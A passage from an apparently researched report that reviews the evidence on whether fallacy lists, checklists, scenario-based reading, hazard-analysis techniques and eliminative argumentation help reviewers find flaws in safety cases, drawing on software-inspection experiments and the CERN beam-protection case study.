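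The final list also excludes two types of fallacy that Reviewer A had found, hasty generalisations and wrongly drawn conclusions. Greenwell and colleagues dropped hasty generalisation because its definition is broad enough to cover most of the other fallacies, so a reviewer could often record the same flaw under another name. They also omitted fallacies that occur in refutations, because safety cases seldom contain refutations. That reason doesn't apply to eliminative argumentation, which depends on them.

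### The announced trials

The 2006 paper ends with a plan for controlled trials with students and professional engineers. Participants would read a set of safety arguments, either with or without the list, and mark the ones they considered fallacious. The difference between the two groups' scores would measure how much the list helped. With enough sound arguments in the set, the trials could also have measured how often the list leads people to reject sound arguments. The plan leaves out the number of participants and whether someone who marked the right argument for the wrong reason would get credit.

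I found no published results of these trials. Some may appear in Greenwell's doctoral dissertation, from about 2007, or in a later paper by his colleagues. Two later papers on automated checks build on his team's work but don't mention any trial.

In a 2005 technical report, Greenwell and colleagues demonstrated their list on three real safety cases, the same three they had drawn on to make it. The demonstration therefore doesn't show how well the list would work on other cases. An independent test would need safety cases that weren't used to make the list, and reviewers who hadn't read those cases before.

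Greenwell and colleagues also developed a way to use the list after a failure to find fallacies in the safety case that might have contributed. Even if this method works, it wouldn't tell us much about whether the list helps reviewers before approval, because investigators already know that something went wrong.

### Experiments on teaching people about fallacies

Psychology studies give some reason to expect a list to help. People asked to judge an argument often judge whether its statements are plausible instead of whether they support the conclusion. They do better when asked to rate the two separately, and a list of fallacies could prompt reviewers to do that.

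Hruschka and Appel (2023), in *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news*, tested a short course with German undergraduates. They randomly assigned students to spend about half an hour reading about either five named fallacies or fake news. For each fallacy, students got an example, an explanation of what was wrong with it and two or three questions for recognising the fallacy. These students also described the fallacies in their own words and answered multiple-choice questions with feedback.

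At least a week later, 58 students from each group judged 15 arguments and explained what was wrong with the ones they considered fallacious. The group that had studied fallacies scored 1.07 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in that group did better than about 86% of the other group.

However, 12 of the 15 arguments were fallacious, and the three sound ones didn't count towards the score, so a student who called everything fallacious would have got full marks for spotting fallacies. The course may even have encouraged this, because it opened with five fallacious arguments and only three of the 58 students recognised all five. Greater suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since half of the score came from the explanations. But Hruschka and Appel don't report how often students rejected the sound arguments.

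The students also rated the accuracy of six real and six fake news stories. The two groups were about equally good at telling the real stories from the fake ones, even though the fallacy group was much better at spotting fallacies. The fallacy group rated the stories as slightly more accurate overall, so their course hadn't made them more distrustful than the other group. There was no untrained group, so we can't tell whether either course helped with the news stories.

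Studies of training against political manipulation have better figures on false alarms. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, some people watched a video about scapegoating, which means unfairly blaming a group for a problem. The table gives the change relative to a control group, in standard deviations.

| Video | Recognising manipulative content | Recognising harmless content |
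|---|---|---|
| Long | +0.36 | −0.20 |
| Short | +0.21 | −0.19 |

With the short video, the loss was almost as large as the gain. The scapegoating videos had the same two effects on content about two other techniques, discrediting people and taking things out of context. Some of the apparent improvement therefore looks like general suspicion. The long video's gain was clearly larger than its loss, which gives more reason to think that its viewers also learned to tell the two kinds of content apart.

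*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes how an online game that trains players to resist misinformation can seem to improve their judgement when it only makes them more sceptical. If players start out believing the false items in a test and doubting the true ones, their ratings of the false items can fall a long way, while their ratings of the true items have little room to fall. Players then seem better at telling true from false. The proportion of false items may matter too. In an earlier experiment, the game raised players' ratings of true items when the test had equal numbers of true and false items, but not when most were false. An experiment on safety arguments would therefore need plenty of sound arguments, including some that look weak at first sight.

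False alarms matter a lot in a safety case if most of the reasoning is sound. Suppose a case has 100 steps of reasoning and 10 are flawed. Without a list, a reviewer catches 5 of the flawed steps and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 sound ones, so 5 of 14 flags (36%) are right. With a list, the reviewer catches 7 but wrongly flags 18, so 7 of 25 (28%) are right. The list raises recall from 50% to 70% but lowers precision from 36% to 28%. Finding two more flaws may well be worth nine more false alarms if one of those flaws could bring down the drone, but a test that counted only the flaws found would not show the extra false alarms.

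It is also unclear how much of the students' improvement would carry over to safety reviewers. Of the five fallacies that Hruschka and Appel taught, only circular reasoning and mistaking correlation for cause are on the 2006 list. Greenwell and colleagues deliberately excluded two of the others, misrepresenting an opponent's argument and asking a loaded question. Gohar and colleagues describe the fallacies in safety cases as often subtle and implicit, so a reviewer may have to work out what the author is assuming before the list can help.

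More recent work on teaching fallacies doesn't show whether a list of them helps reviewers. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, built a chatbot that questions people about their reasoning. Twenty participants rated its helpfulness at 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for a chatbot without the special teaching method. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether the participants spotted more fallacies afterwards.

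### Can a computer check for fallacies by rule?

A program that applies fixed rules doesn't get tired or skip repeated flaws, as Reviewer A did. But ordinary GSN software can't interpret the text inside each box, so it can only check the shape of the diagram, such as whether every branch ends in evidence. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues propose rewriting that text in predicate logic, a formal language for stating the properties of things and the relations between them, and suggest how a program could then deal with six fallacies.

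| Fallacy | How the program would deal with it |
|---|---|
| Improper authority | Look up the cited standard or expert in a database and check that it covers the right field |
| Misleading language | Give "safe", "reliable" and "dependable" separate fixed meanings, so that authors can't swap them |
| Faulty analogy | Flag "X is like Y and Y is safe, so X is safe" unless the author states that the differences are minor |
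| Circular argument | Trace the argument and flag any claim that ends up supporting itself |
| Fallacious composition | Flag "the parts are safe, so the whole is safe" unless the author states that the parts don't interact |
| Confusing necessary and sufficient conditions | Flag "X is safe under this condition, so X is safe" |

These rules mostly test whether a statement is present, not whether it is true. An author can satisfy the analogy rule by adding that the differences are minor, even if they aren't. The composition rule has another problem, because parts of real systems nearly always interact. In the whole-airspace case, controllers hand aircraft over to each other, so an honest author couldn't state that the regions don't interact. The author would need to argue that the handovers are safe, but the rule as written doesn't allow for that argument.

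Someone also has to translate the safety case into logic, and may choose one reading of an ambiguous phrase without noticing the ambiguity. The program won't detect a circular argument that repeats the claim in different words unless the translator uses the same symbols for both wordings.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't adequately evaluated their method, and they report no detection rates. They suggest running it on the safety cases that Greenwell and colleagues studied, to see whether it finds the same fallacies. That would be a useful first check, but it would have the same weakness as the 2005 demonstration, because Yuan and colleagues built their vocabulary from one of those cases, the whole-airspace study.

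*Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, by Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez, addresses one fallacy in a narrower kind of argument. A process-based argument supports the claim that a system is safe by showing that its developers followed, or plan to follow, the process that a standard prescribes. Engineers enter the requirements, the planned tasks, the people responsible and the available evidence into a modelling tool. A program compares the plan with the requirements and reports any requirement that has neither matching evidence nor a reason for its absence. After the engineers fill the gaps, another program generates the safety argument from the corrected plan.

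Ul Muram and colleagues demonstrated the checker on a development plan for software that controls a satellite's orientation and orbit. The checker reported sufficient evidence of skills for three roles and gaps for two. The plan had no evidence that the control engineer held a university degree or had worked with three required software tools, and no evidence at all of the development team leader's skills. After the engineers corrected the plan, the checker found no further gaps. Ul Muram and colleagues don't say how many gaps an engineer would have found by hand, and they didn't measure the checker's misses or false alarms.

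The checker can miss less than a person only if its list of requirements is complete. The space standard in this example didn't specify the skills for each role, so Ul Muram and colleagues took some from a railway standard and others from industry practice. If they had forgotten a necessary skill, the checker would not have reported it missing. The published algorithm also looks for exact matches, so a certificate with a slightly different name could trigger a false alarm. Even a matching certificate doesn't show that the engineer can do the job.

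## Do checklists and other guided methods find more than unaided review?

No published experiment seems to compare checklist-based review of a safety case with unaided review. Practitioners check assurance cases against checklists, and Yu and colleagues list several published procedures for reviewing a case by hand, including one that assesses structure and content separately. But a written procedure doesn't show that reviewers find more defeaters with it. *Safety Cases*, a paper on the evidence for such methods, treats even how to measure their efficacy as an open question.

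In the nearest experiments, participants inspected software documents, reviewed code or identified hazards. They didn't review safety cases, so the results apply here only by analogy.

### Similar task: inspecting software requirements

A requirements document states what a piece of software must do. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) used 48 graduate students, in teams of three, to compare three ways of checking such documents by reading them.

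The "unaided" reviewers got only a list of eight general types of fault. Checklist reviewers also got detailed questions taken from industrial checklists, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" Scenario reviewers got a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault. Each member of a scenario team had a different class: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

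Every team inspected a 24-page document describing a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator and a 31-page document describing a car's cruise control. The researchers knew of 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second. These faults were either in the original documents or introduced accidentally during reformatting, rather than planted. Reviewers had two hours to read a document alone, then up to two hours in a meeting to draw up the team's list of faults.

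Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers from Lucent Technologies (*Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*). The table shows the average share of known faults on a team's final list.

| Method | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
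| Checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| Scenarios | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

Scenario teams did best in every column and checklist teams did worst. Over both documents, student teams using scenarios found 51% of the faults and professional teams found 38%, compared with 35% and 21% for the other two methods combined. The difference between the checklist and unaided reading was statistically significant only among the professionals.

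Each figure for professionals is the average of only two teams. The two teams behind the 43%, for example, found 31% and 55%. With every method, the professionals found fewer faults than the students. This may be because most of each document was in a formal notation that industry rarely used, while the students were taking a course in formal methods.

The unaided reviewers had a list of fault types, which makes the result harder to apply to safety cases. The experiment in effect compared a short list with a long one, so it can't show how much a checklist helps someone who has no list. Teams that began with scenarios also had to keep using them for the second document, because the researchers worried that these teams would carry the procedures over into unaided reading. Porter and Votta concede that these teams may have been more able. They don't report how many false alarms each method produced.

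The experiments also tested whether the team meetings helped. Meetings could add new faults, but they could also lose faults that a reviewer had found alone and the team left off its list. The professionals' meetings added 5.0% of the known faults and lost 6.7%, while the students' meetings added 3.9% and lost 7.2%. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues talked some reviewers out of real faults and that other reviewers forgot faults they had found. Safety-case reviewers could avoid this loss by handing in their individual notes before they meet.

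### Do the results hold up when others repeat them?

*A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) reports an independent replication that used the original researchers' materials. It found no evidence that scenarios worked better, but confirmed that meetings don't improve the detection rate. Differences in culture and skills made the materials hard to use in the new setting, which may partly explain why the replication found no advantage for scenarios.

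Researchers have studied a related method, perspective-based reading, more often. Each reviewer reads the document from the point of view of someone who will use it, such as a tester or a designer. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) summarises this research favourably. It reports that the method was more effective than checklists in one experiment with 50 students, that it helped professional developers in another, and that several replications had similar results.

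Ciolkowski (2009) combined the measured effects from separate experiments in a meta-analysis, *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, and found less favourable results. Perspective-based reading had no clear overall benefit for teams. On requirements documents, it did better than unaided reading but worse than checklists. He also found strong signs of researcher bias.

This is only weak evidence that checklists beat unaided reading. Checklists beat a method that beats unaided reading, but the two comparisons may come from different experiments, with different documents and people. The inference also conflicts with the direct comparison by Porter and colleagues, in which the checklist did no better than unaided reading.

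The signs of bias matter because the people who develop a method often run its first tests, and they may teach it better than the alternatives or write materials that happen to suit it. Porter and his colleagues developed the scenarios themselves and found a large benefit in both of their studies, whereas Fusaro and colleagues found none. I therefore put little weight on the size of the benefit in Porter's studies, although scenarios may well help in some settings.

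### Why might a scenario work better than a checklist?

A reviewer can tick off a checklist question after a glance at the page, but a scenario requires the reviewer to produce something, such as a list of every function that uses a certain value, and producing it can expose a gap. Porter and Votta argue that checklists are unsystematic because their questions are general and come with no concrete strategy for answering them.

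In the drone's safety case, a checklist might include the question "Is the evidence about the battery sufficient?" A reviewer who sees a battery test report may answer yes and move on. A scenario might have the reviewer list each way the pilot learns how much charge is left, then find the test that shows each reading is accurate. The reviewer would write "battery monitor" and look for a calibration test, which makes a missing test hard to overlook.

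However, the scenarios in these experiments differed from the checklists both in including instructions on how to search and in giving each reviewer a narrower target. Either difference could explain the benefit.

*Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection* (Lanubile and Calefato, 2004) tested whether instructions on how to search help reviewers who already have a perspective to focus on. Of 43 graduate students, some used scenarios and others used checklists focused on the same perspectives, so only the instructions differed. Lanubile and Calefato found no evidence that the instructions affected how many defects the students found or how quickly they found them. The students preferred the focused checklists. A preliminary study by Denger, Ciolkowski and Lanubile (2004) had shown a tendency in favour of such instructions, but the later experiment didn't confirm it.

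A larger experiment did find a benefit. Winkler, Biffl and Thurnher (2005), in *Investigating the Impact of Active Guidance on Design Inspection*, had 127 participants in Vienna look for planted defects in a software design. They compared three methods:

- A generic checklist, with no advice on how to work through the document.
- A guided checklist, which told inspectors to rank the requirements by importance and then trace them through the design, one after another.
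- Usage-based reading, in which inspectors followed typical uses of the system that experts had already ranked by importance.

Inspectors with the guided checklist found more major defects per hour than those with the generic one. Inspectors who used usage-based reading found a larger share of the defects than those with either checklist, and found them faster.

The advantage of usage-based reading may be partly artificial, because the experts who ranked the uses knew about the planted defects. Their ranking could have led inspectors towards those defects, and nobody can provide that help for a real safety case. The measured effort also excluded the time the experts spent preparing the materials. The guided checklist is a fairer test, since inspectors made their own rankings. But the checklist also changed what they looked at first, so its benefit may have come from starting with important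 requirements rather than from having steps to follow.

For a safety case, the simplest approach to try is therefore to give each reviewer a short checklist on one subject. One person could examine the evidence, another the assumptions and a third the conditions of use. Detailed scripts take longer to write, and the experiment that isolated their effect found no benefit.

### Similar task: reviewing code after seeing someone else's comment

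A narrow checklist might make reviewers overlook everything that isn't on it. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested a similar worry about code review, where developers can usually see earlier reviewers' comments. They expected a comment about one type of bug to prime reviewers, meaning that it would bring that type to mind, help them find more bugs like it and distract them from others.

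Researchers randomly assigned 85 developers to review code with or without an earlier reviewer's comment. Each developer reviewed one of two pieces of code. Each piece contained three planted bugs, two of one type and one of another, and the comment pointed out one of the two that shared a type. The researchers then checked which developers found the other two bugs.

In one piece of code, the comment was about a missing check for "null", without which a function may crash if it receives no value where it expects one. Reviewers seldom look for this in a function's inputs because they expect the calling code to handle it. In the other piece, the comment was about a corner case (an unusual input for which the program returns a wrong answer), which reviewers normally do look for.

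| Subject of the comment | Remaining bug | Found by those who saw the comment | Found by those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null check | Same type | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Null check | Other type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Corner case | Same type | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Corner case | Other type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Reviewers who saw the comment about the null check were much more likely to find the second bug of that type. The difference for the corner case could easily be due to chance. Spadini and colleagues conclude that a comment works as a reminder when it concerns something reviewers would otherwise ignore.

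By analogy, a checklist for safety cases should concentrate on what competent reviewers tend to forget, because a question that every reviewer would ask anyway takes time and adds little. The comparison may overstate how much checklists help, though. The comment showed reviewers a real bug in the code they were reviewing, and a general question such as "Could any input be null?" is a weaker reminder.

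The evidence that comments don't distract reviewers is less convincing. In both pieces of code, people who saw the comment found the other type of bug somewhat less often. Overall, 27 of 43 (63%) found it with a comment and 30 of 42 (71%) without. The difference was not statistically significant for either piece of code, but the experiment was too small to rule out a serious loss. For the code with the null comment, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding the other bug runs from an 11-fold fall to a doubling.

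Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger sample with the same proportions would show only a trivial effect. I disagree, because a fall from 82% to 67% would matter a great deal if a missed flaw could bring down an aircraft. Until someone runs a larger experiment, it seems prudent to have reviewers read the safety case once and write down their concerns before they see a checklist or each other's comments.

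### Similar task: identifying hazards

Code and requirements reviewers search a text for faults. Hazard analysis is more open-ended, because analysts start from a description of a system and try to think of what could go wrong. This is closer to looking for a rebutting defeater, such as a strong headwind that drains the drone's battery.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared three ways to do it:

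- Fault tree analysis starts from an accident or failure and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. For the drone, an analyst might start from a crash.
- Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts, and asks how each could fail and what would happen next. The analyst might start from a dead battery cell.
- Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats the system as a set of control loops and asks which commands could be unsafe. The analyst might ask what happens if the pilot sends the drone home too late, even though every part is working.

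The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most with little experience of safety analysis. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups of seven. Each group analysed train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, using a different technique for each, so that every technique was used once on every system. The groups had two hours of training in each technique and two hours to apply it. They wrote down software safety requirements, which are statements of what the software must do or avoid to keep the system safe.

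The table's first column of figures shows the share of all reported requirements that came from each technique. The next shows the share of requirement types that the technique covered. The last, calculated for this report, is the first divided by the time taken.

| Technique | Share of requirements | Types covered | Average time | Share per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes | 16% |
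| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes | 21% |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes | 23% |

STPA took the longest and produced the most requirements, and it also produced slightly more per hour than the other two techniques. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner nevertheless call the other two more efficient because those techniques took less time.

The name "recall" for the first measure is misleading. The three shares add up to 100%. If the total counted each distinct requirement once, any requirement found by two groups would push the sum above 100%. So either no two groups found the same requirement, or the total counts duplicates more than once. In both cases, the figures show how much each technique contributed to the combined total, not how much of a complete list it found. The scores also include no measure of precision, so a technique could score well by producing many trivial or mistaken requirements.

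The sample is also smaller than it looks, because each group handed in one joint report per system. The comparison uses nine reports, three for each technique. The differences in the share of requirements were statistically significant, but one unusually productive group could have strongly influenced them. No group worked without a technique, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the three works better than unaided thinking.

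Other comparisons of hazard analysis methods have the same gap. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe an experiment in which Jung and colleagues compared two kinds of fault tree, first with seven academic staff and then with eleven industry experts. The newer kind seemed promising for people with little experience. Mouaffo and colleagues ran two experiments, with 14 and 27 participants, and found that the methods differed in how applicable people thought they were and in how long they took.

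Leveson, who developed STPA, and colleagues compared it with a standard aerospace procedure in a case study of an aircraft's wheel brakes. They reported that STPA identified hazards that the standard procedure had left out, especially ones involving software and people. The history of scenario-based reading is a reason to wait for independent tests before relying on a result from a method's own developer.

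The hazard experiments suggest that where people start a search affects what they find. Someone who starts by asking which parts could break is unlikely to think of an accident in which nothing breaks. Reviewers of a safety case could therefore start from different places, for example with one working down from the top claim and another working up from the evidence.

### How well does the analogy hold?

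Requirements documents and safety cases are both long, and their flaws can be spread over distant pages. Reviewers seldom have time to examine every part with equal care, so a method that directs their attention well could help with both. Researchers can also plant faults in either, as Winkler and colleagues did in a software design.

The requirements reviewers had two hours, whereas the six reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* each spent about a day a week for three months on one safety case. They started with an unstructured reading, each listing concerns independently, and later searched the literature and built arguments against the case. Reviewers with that much time may eventually think of most of what a checklist would cover. But they also have time to use demanding methods properly, so it isn't clear whether extra time makes guidance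 more or less valuable.

A bigger difference is that software inspectors often have a specification to check against. In Vienna, inspectors with the guided checklist traced each requirement through the design and reported any mismatch. Even in the safety inspections studied by Briand, Falessi and colleagues in *Traceability and sysml design slices to support safety inspections*, inspectors compare a design with a set of safety requirements. A safety-case reviewer can check some things against a standard, but no document lists everything that a sound argument for a particular drone in a particular place must contain. It is also easier to settle whether a software bug is real. A developer can run the program with a null input and see whether it crashes, whereas engineers may still disagree about whether two short test flights are enough evidence.

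Omissions are a harder problem. The requirements experiments included them, as four of the eight fault types were kinds of missing information and one of the three scenarios was partly about missing functions. But a requirements document often contains clues to what is missing, such as an output that it names but never defines. If whoever wrote the drone's safety case never thought about wind, there may be no such clue, and a checklist will help only if its writer did think of wind.

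The argument for dividing work among reviewers may also be weaker for safety cases. Porter and Votta expected scenarios to help partly because reviewers with the same general instructions duplicate each other's work. Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers had no list and no division of labour, yet both found only 8 of the 45 problems they identified between them. If that is typical, reviewers duplicate little work, and separate assignments would have to help by making each reviewer search more thoroughly.

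The finding I most expect to carry over to safety cases is that a generic checklist adds little for reviewers who already know the common types of fault. A question like "Is the evidence sufficient?" leaves all the hard thinking to the reviewer, whether they are reviewing software or a safety case. A task such as "Describe a flight on which every statement in this argument is true and the drone still runs out of power" requires more of the reviewer, and might lead them to think of wind without a checklist. But nobody seems to have compared tasks like that with unaided review of a safety case.

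## How well does eliminative argumentation do?

Eliminative argumentation makes the search for defeaters part of writing the safety case. The best evidence on the method is one large case study, in which an experienced team recorded 105 defeaters and the system's engineers accepted nearly all of them as relevant. But the study had no comparison group, so we don't know whether another technique would have found as many.

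### How the method works

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, sends two beams of particles round a 27-kilometre ring at nearly the speed of light. Each beam has as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, so a stray beam can badly damage the machine. A protection system watches for stray particles and, if it detects too many, steers the beams into a large graphite block, which engineers call a beam dump.

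Viger, Joyce and colleagues, in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (2025), describe an assurance case for this protection system. The part about the graphite block runs roughly as follows:

- Claim: the block will safely absorb beams from the collider.
- Defeater: unless a beam's energy is so concentrated that it heats the block past its maximum safe temperature.
- Strategy for answering the defeater: consider how much heat the block can take and how it cools.
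- Inference rule: if the block can take the heat of one beam, and has time to cool after each dump, it will never get too hot.
- Evidence about cooling: a check after each run prevents a new experiment from starting while the block may be too hot.

Each item on this list is open to further doubt. For example, someone might object that the check relies on a faulty temperature reading. This objection would be an undermining defeater, with its own answer beneath it. The authors continue until they have answered every doubt with evidence they accept, or have no more answers.

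Some answers to defeaters come from a different part of the system. A nearby claim is that the dumping system's absorbers can safely take stray particles. The evidence for it depends on the assumption that the beam's particles are packed at their normal density, which the dumping system doesn't control. The team recorded this as a defeater and answered it by pointing to the part of the argument about the beam monitors. They found six such links between parts of the argument, all underneath defeaters.

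A doubt that nobody can answer stays in the diagram. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large* (Millet, Diemert and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report on the same assurance case, labels such a doubt "undeveloped" if no answer is available and "residual" if it is unresolved but considered acceptable. Someone still has to decide whether a residual doubt really is acceptable. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026), Diemert recalls that doubts raised this way delayed the deployment of at least one high-risk piece of infrastructure.

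Listing doubts doesn't guarantee that the list is complete. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues concede in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (2023) that eliminative argumentation only replaces the question "Do the sub-claims completely support the top-level claim?" with "Have all doubts been identified?" They recommend also arguing that the list is complete, for instance by citing the experience of the people who drew it up.

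### The Large Hadron Collider study

Three engineers at Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian firm that specialises in assurance cases, wrote the argument with a doctoral student over about three months. They worked from public documents about the protection system, and five other engineers reviewed the draft. The finished argument had 506 nodes, including 146 claims, 105 defeaters and 70 pieces of evidence. The recorded effort was 91.9 working days, including time spent learning how the system works.

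The team sorted the defeaters by how well the public documents dealt with them. Three senior CERN engineers then received the sorted list and edit access to the argument. The table shows how the sorting changed after their review.

| How well the documents dealt with the defeater | Team's count | After CERN's review |
|---|---|---|
| Risk not mitigated (residual) | 9 | 7 |
| Scenario not explored | 6 | 3 |
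| Addressed, but not in detail | 24 | 14 |
| Detailed, but with no simple or obvious mitigation | 50 | 57 |
| Detailed, with precise mitigation | 13 | 23 |
| Not a relevant risk | 3 | 1 |

After the review, 94 defeaters were classed as known to CERN's engineers and at least touched on in the documents. Ten others were relevant but not detailed in the public documents, and one was irrelevant.

To calculate precision, Viger and colleagues took the 102 defeaters that their team had considered relevant. CERN's engineers rejected none of them, so precision was 102/102, or 100%. For recall, they counted six misses:

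- Two were defeaters that the team had written down but wrongly dismissed as irrelevant.
- Three were statements that the team had treated as claims and CERN's engineers turned into defeaters.
- One was new, a doubt about whether the beam loss monitors process the beam's energy correctly.

Recall was therefore 102/108, or 94%. Viger and colleagues conclude that the method has high precision and recall.

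### Is recall really 94%?

The 94% is the team's share of a list that the team had mostly written. CERN's engineers didn't draw up their own list of defeaters before they saw the team's. Suppose the protection system has 200 valid defeaters. The argument contained 104 of them, so true recall would be 52%, but the calculation would still give 94% as long as the engineers added only a few. People who have just read a hundred doubts may find it hard to think of different ones, and Viger and colleagues don't report how long the engineers spent looking. Independent lists would at least have allowed an estimate of the total number of defeaters, based on how much the lists overlapped.

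The precision figure has firmer support. CERN's engineers know the machine well and had some reason to defend it, yet they accepted all 102 doubts as relevant. But a doubt counted as relevant even if CERN had dealt with it long ago. Many of the doubts may also have been easy to derive from the documents. For example, a document that describes a backup transmission line already implies that the main line could fail. Such doubts help explain why a system is safe, but finding them doesn't show that the method exposes dangers people have overlooked.

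The ten defeaters missing from the public documents are better evidence of that, but CERN may already know about a doubt that its public documents don't mention. The team first put 15 defeaters in the two worst categories, then moved five out after the engineers explained the safeguards or pointed to other public information. Millet and colleagues say that ten defeaters "expose unmitigated risks", which is a stronger claim than the later paper supports. For three of the ten, CERN's engineers confirmed only that the documents the team had used contained no mitigation. Viger and colleagues report changes to the argument after the review, but no changes to the machine.

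It is also unclear how much of the team's success came from the method. Critical Systems Labs (2011) had already audited the beam loss monitors for CERN and described them as a single point of failure for the collider's protection. Viger and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge from the firm's earlier audits helped with the new argument. Previous experience also made the results of the interface study by Jeffries and colleagues harder to interpret. But Millet and colleagues say that most of the team had never built a large argument with this method, so its success didn't depend on long practice with it.

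Without a comparison group, we can't separate these influences. A team with the same background and 92 days might have found as many defeaters with a checklist or a hazard analysis, or by reading the documents. Viger and colleagues call the effort negligible beside the ten years it took to build the collider and the roughly $200 million they estimate for the protection system, but almost any review would look small by that standard. The effort works out at nearly a day per defeater, or about nine days for each of the ten that the public documents didn't detail, although the team also built the rest of the argument in that time.

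The people who assessed the method also had an interest in it. Three of the paper's eight authors are affiliated with Critical Systems Labs, which sells the software the team used to draw the argument. The team that wrote the defeaters also did the first sorting. Three CERN engineers provided an outside check on that sorting, but they are also authors of the paper.

Viger and colleagues discuss some of these limits:

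- They studied only one system. They reply that a large safety-critical system probably shares problems with others.
- Other systems may have less documentation. They expect lower precision and recall for systems less mature than this one.
- The way they collected feedback could have affected the results. They reply that they used two methods, the review of the list and CERN's direct edits to the argument.
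- Their measures may not capture how useful the defeaters are.

The reply about feedback doesn't solve the problem with recall, because both methods started from the team's own work. The paper says the missing comparison was outside the study's scope and offers its results as a benchmark for future studies. It doesn't list the firm's commercial interest among the threats to validity.

### What other users report

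The nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, reports that the company had prepared assurance cases for this product in six earlier years, each with a GSN argument and a probabilistic model, and that all six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, the company added eliminative argumentation to GSN and found more than 20 problems that it had missed before. Some were trivial, but others took time to fix and led to 13 formal requests to the certification body, each with a plan to fix the problem.

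One problem involved a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automated code check whenever they submit a change for review. When asked whether they followed the rule, programmers had always said yes, and a spot check had supported this. When asked if they could think of a time they hadn't, some said that colleagues didn't always publish new results after revising a change. They had worried about this for some time but had never had a good chance to mention it.

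Hobbs believes this change of question explains much of the improvement. If so, a company could get part of the benefit by asking its engineers the same question in an ordinary review, without drawing any defeaters. He also says earlier audits could have found all the problems he describes, but didn't. Some of the 20 may not have existed in earlier years, and the staff may have looked harder because the method was new. He gives no figure for the time spent, although the company saved a lot of work because it no longer needed the separate probabilistic model.

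Other reports count the defeaters people wrote but not how many were valid. Diemert, who works for Critical Systems Labs, collected figures for six arguments. Five of them include the number of doubts left as residual:

| Argument | Defeaters | Left as residual | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Hadron Collider | 105 | 9 | 9% |
| Industrial argument 1 | 153 | 19 | 12% |
| Industrial argument 2 | 130 | 28 | 22% |
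| Industrial argument 3 | 79 | 7 | 9% |
| Ventilator | 81 | 37 | 46% |

These figures show that people can use the method at industrial scale and that they leave some doubts unresolved, but not which team searched best. The ventilator's high share could mean that the design was immature, that little evidence was available or that the authors were unusually candid.

### Should the argument be negative or positive?

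In its pure form, eliminative argumentation is a negative argument. The safety case's author tries to refute the claim "the system is unsafe" by refuting every reason it might be true. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer a positive argument, which supports the claim "the system is safe", with defeaters added alongside.

For the graphite block, a positive argument would support the claim directly with facts about heat capacity and cooling. The doubt about overheating would appear beside the claim until somebody refuted it, and could then remain as a comment. In the CERN argument, the same facts support the claim only by answering that doubt, so the doubt remains a step in the finished argument.

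Bloomfield and colleagues want the finished argument to be readable without its history. They quote a colleague's view that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", and their software can hide old defeaters from evaluators who want to judge the case independently. But they accept that evaluators may want to know which objections the authors considered, and that negative arguments can help against confirmation bias. Their method allows authors to use such arguments.

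Positive and negative arguments have the same logical weakness. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a newly installed light. In a positive argument, the light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all fine. A negative argument refutes the claim that the light is faulty by showing that none of the three is faulty. Both fail if something else matters, such as whether the bulb will last. Bloomfield and colleagues say that positive and negative cases have the same meaning and differ only in whether authors usually try to support or refute them.

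The methods also differ less in practice than you would expect from their names. Diemert and colleagues note that the original method didn't let authors support a claim with narrower claims, but that users now do this because it is useful. The CERN argument starts from a positive claim and splits it into four more, one for each main part of the protection system. And Bloomfield and colleagues tell developers to raise doubts deliberately.

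Positive arguments differ in how they handle open doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the approach of Bloomfield and colleagues to advanced AI systems, and treats a safety case as incomplete until its authors have dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a positive safety case with a separate table of defeaters, some still open. One is that continued use of AI agents may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. The table lists this as a doubt that more evidence can't resolve. According to the paper, an open defeater shows where the case needs more work and doesn't mean that the case will fail.

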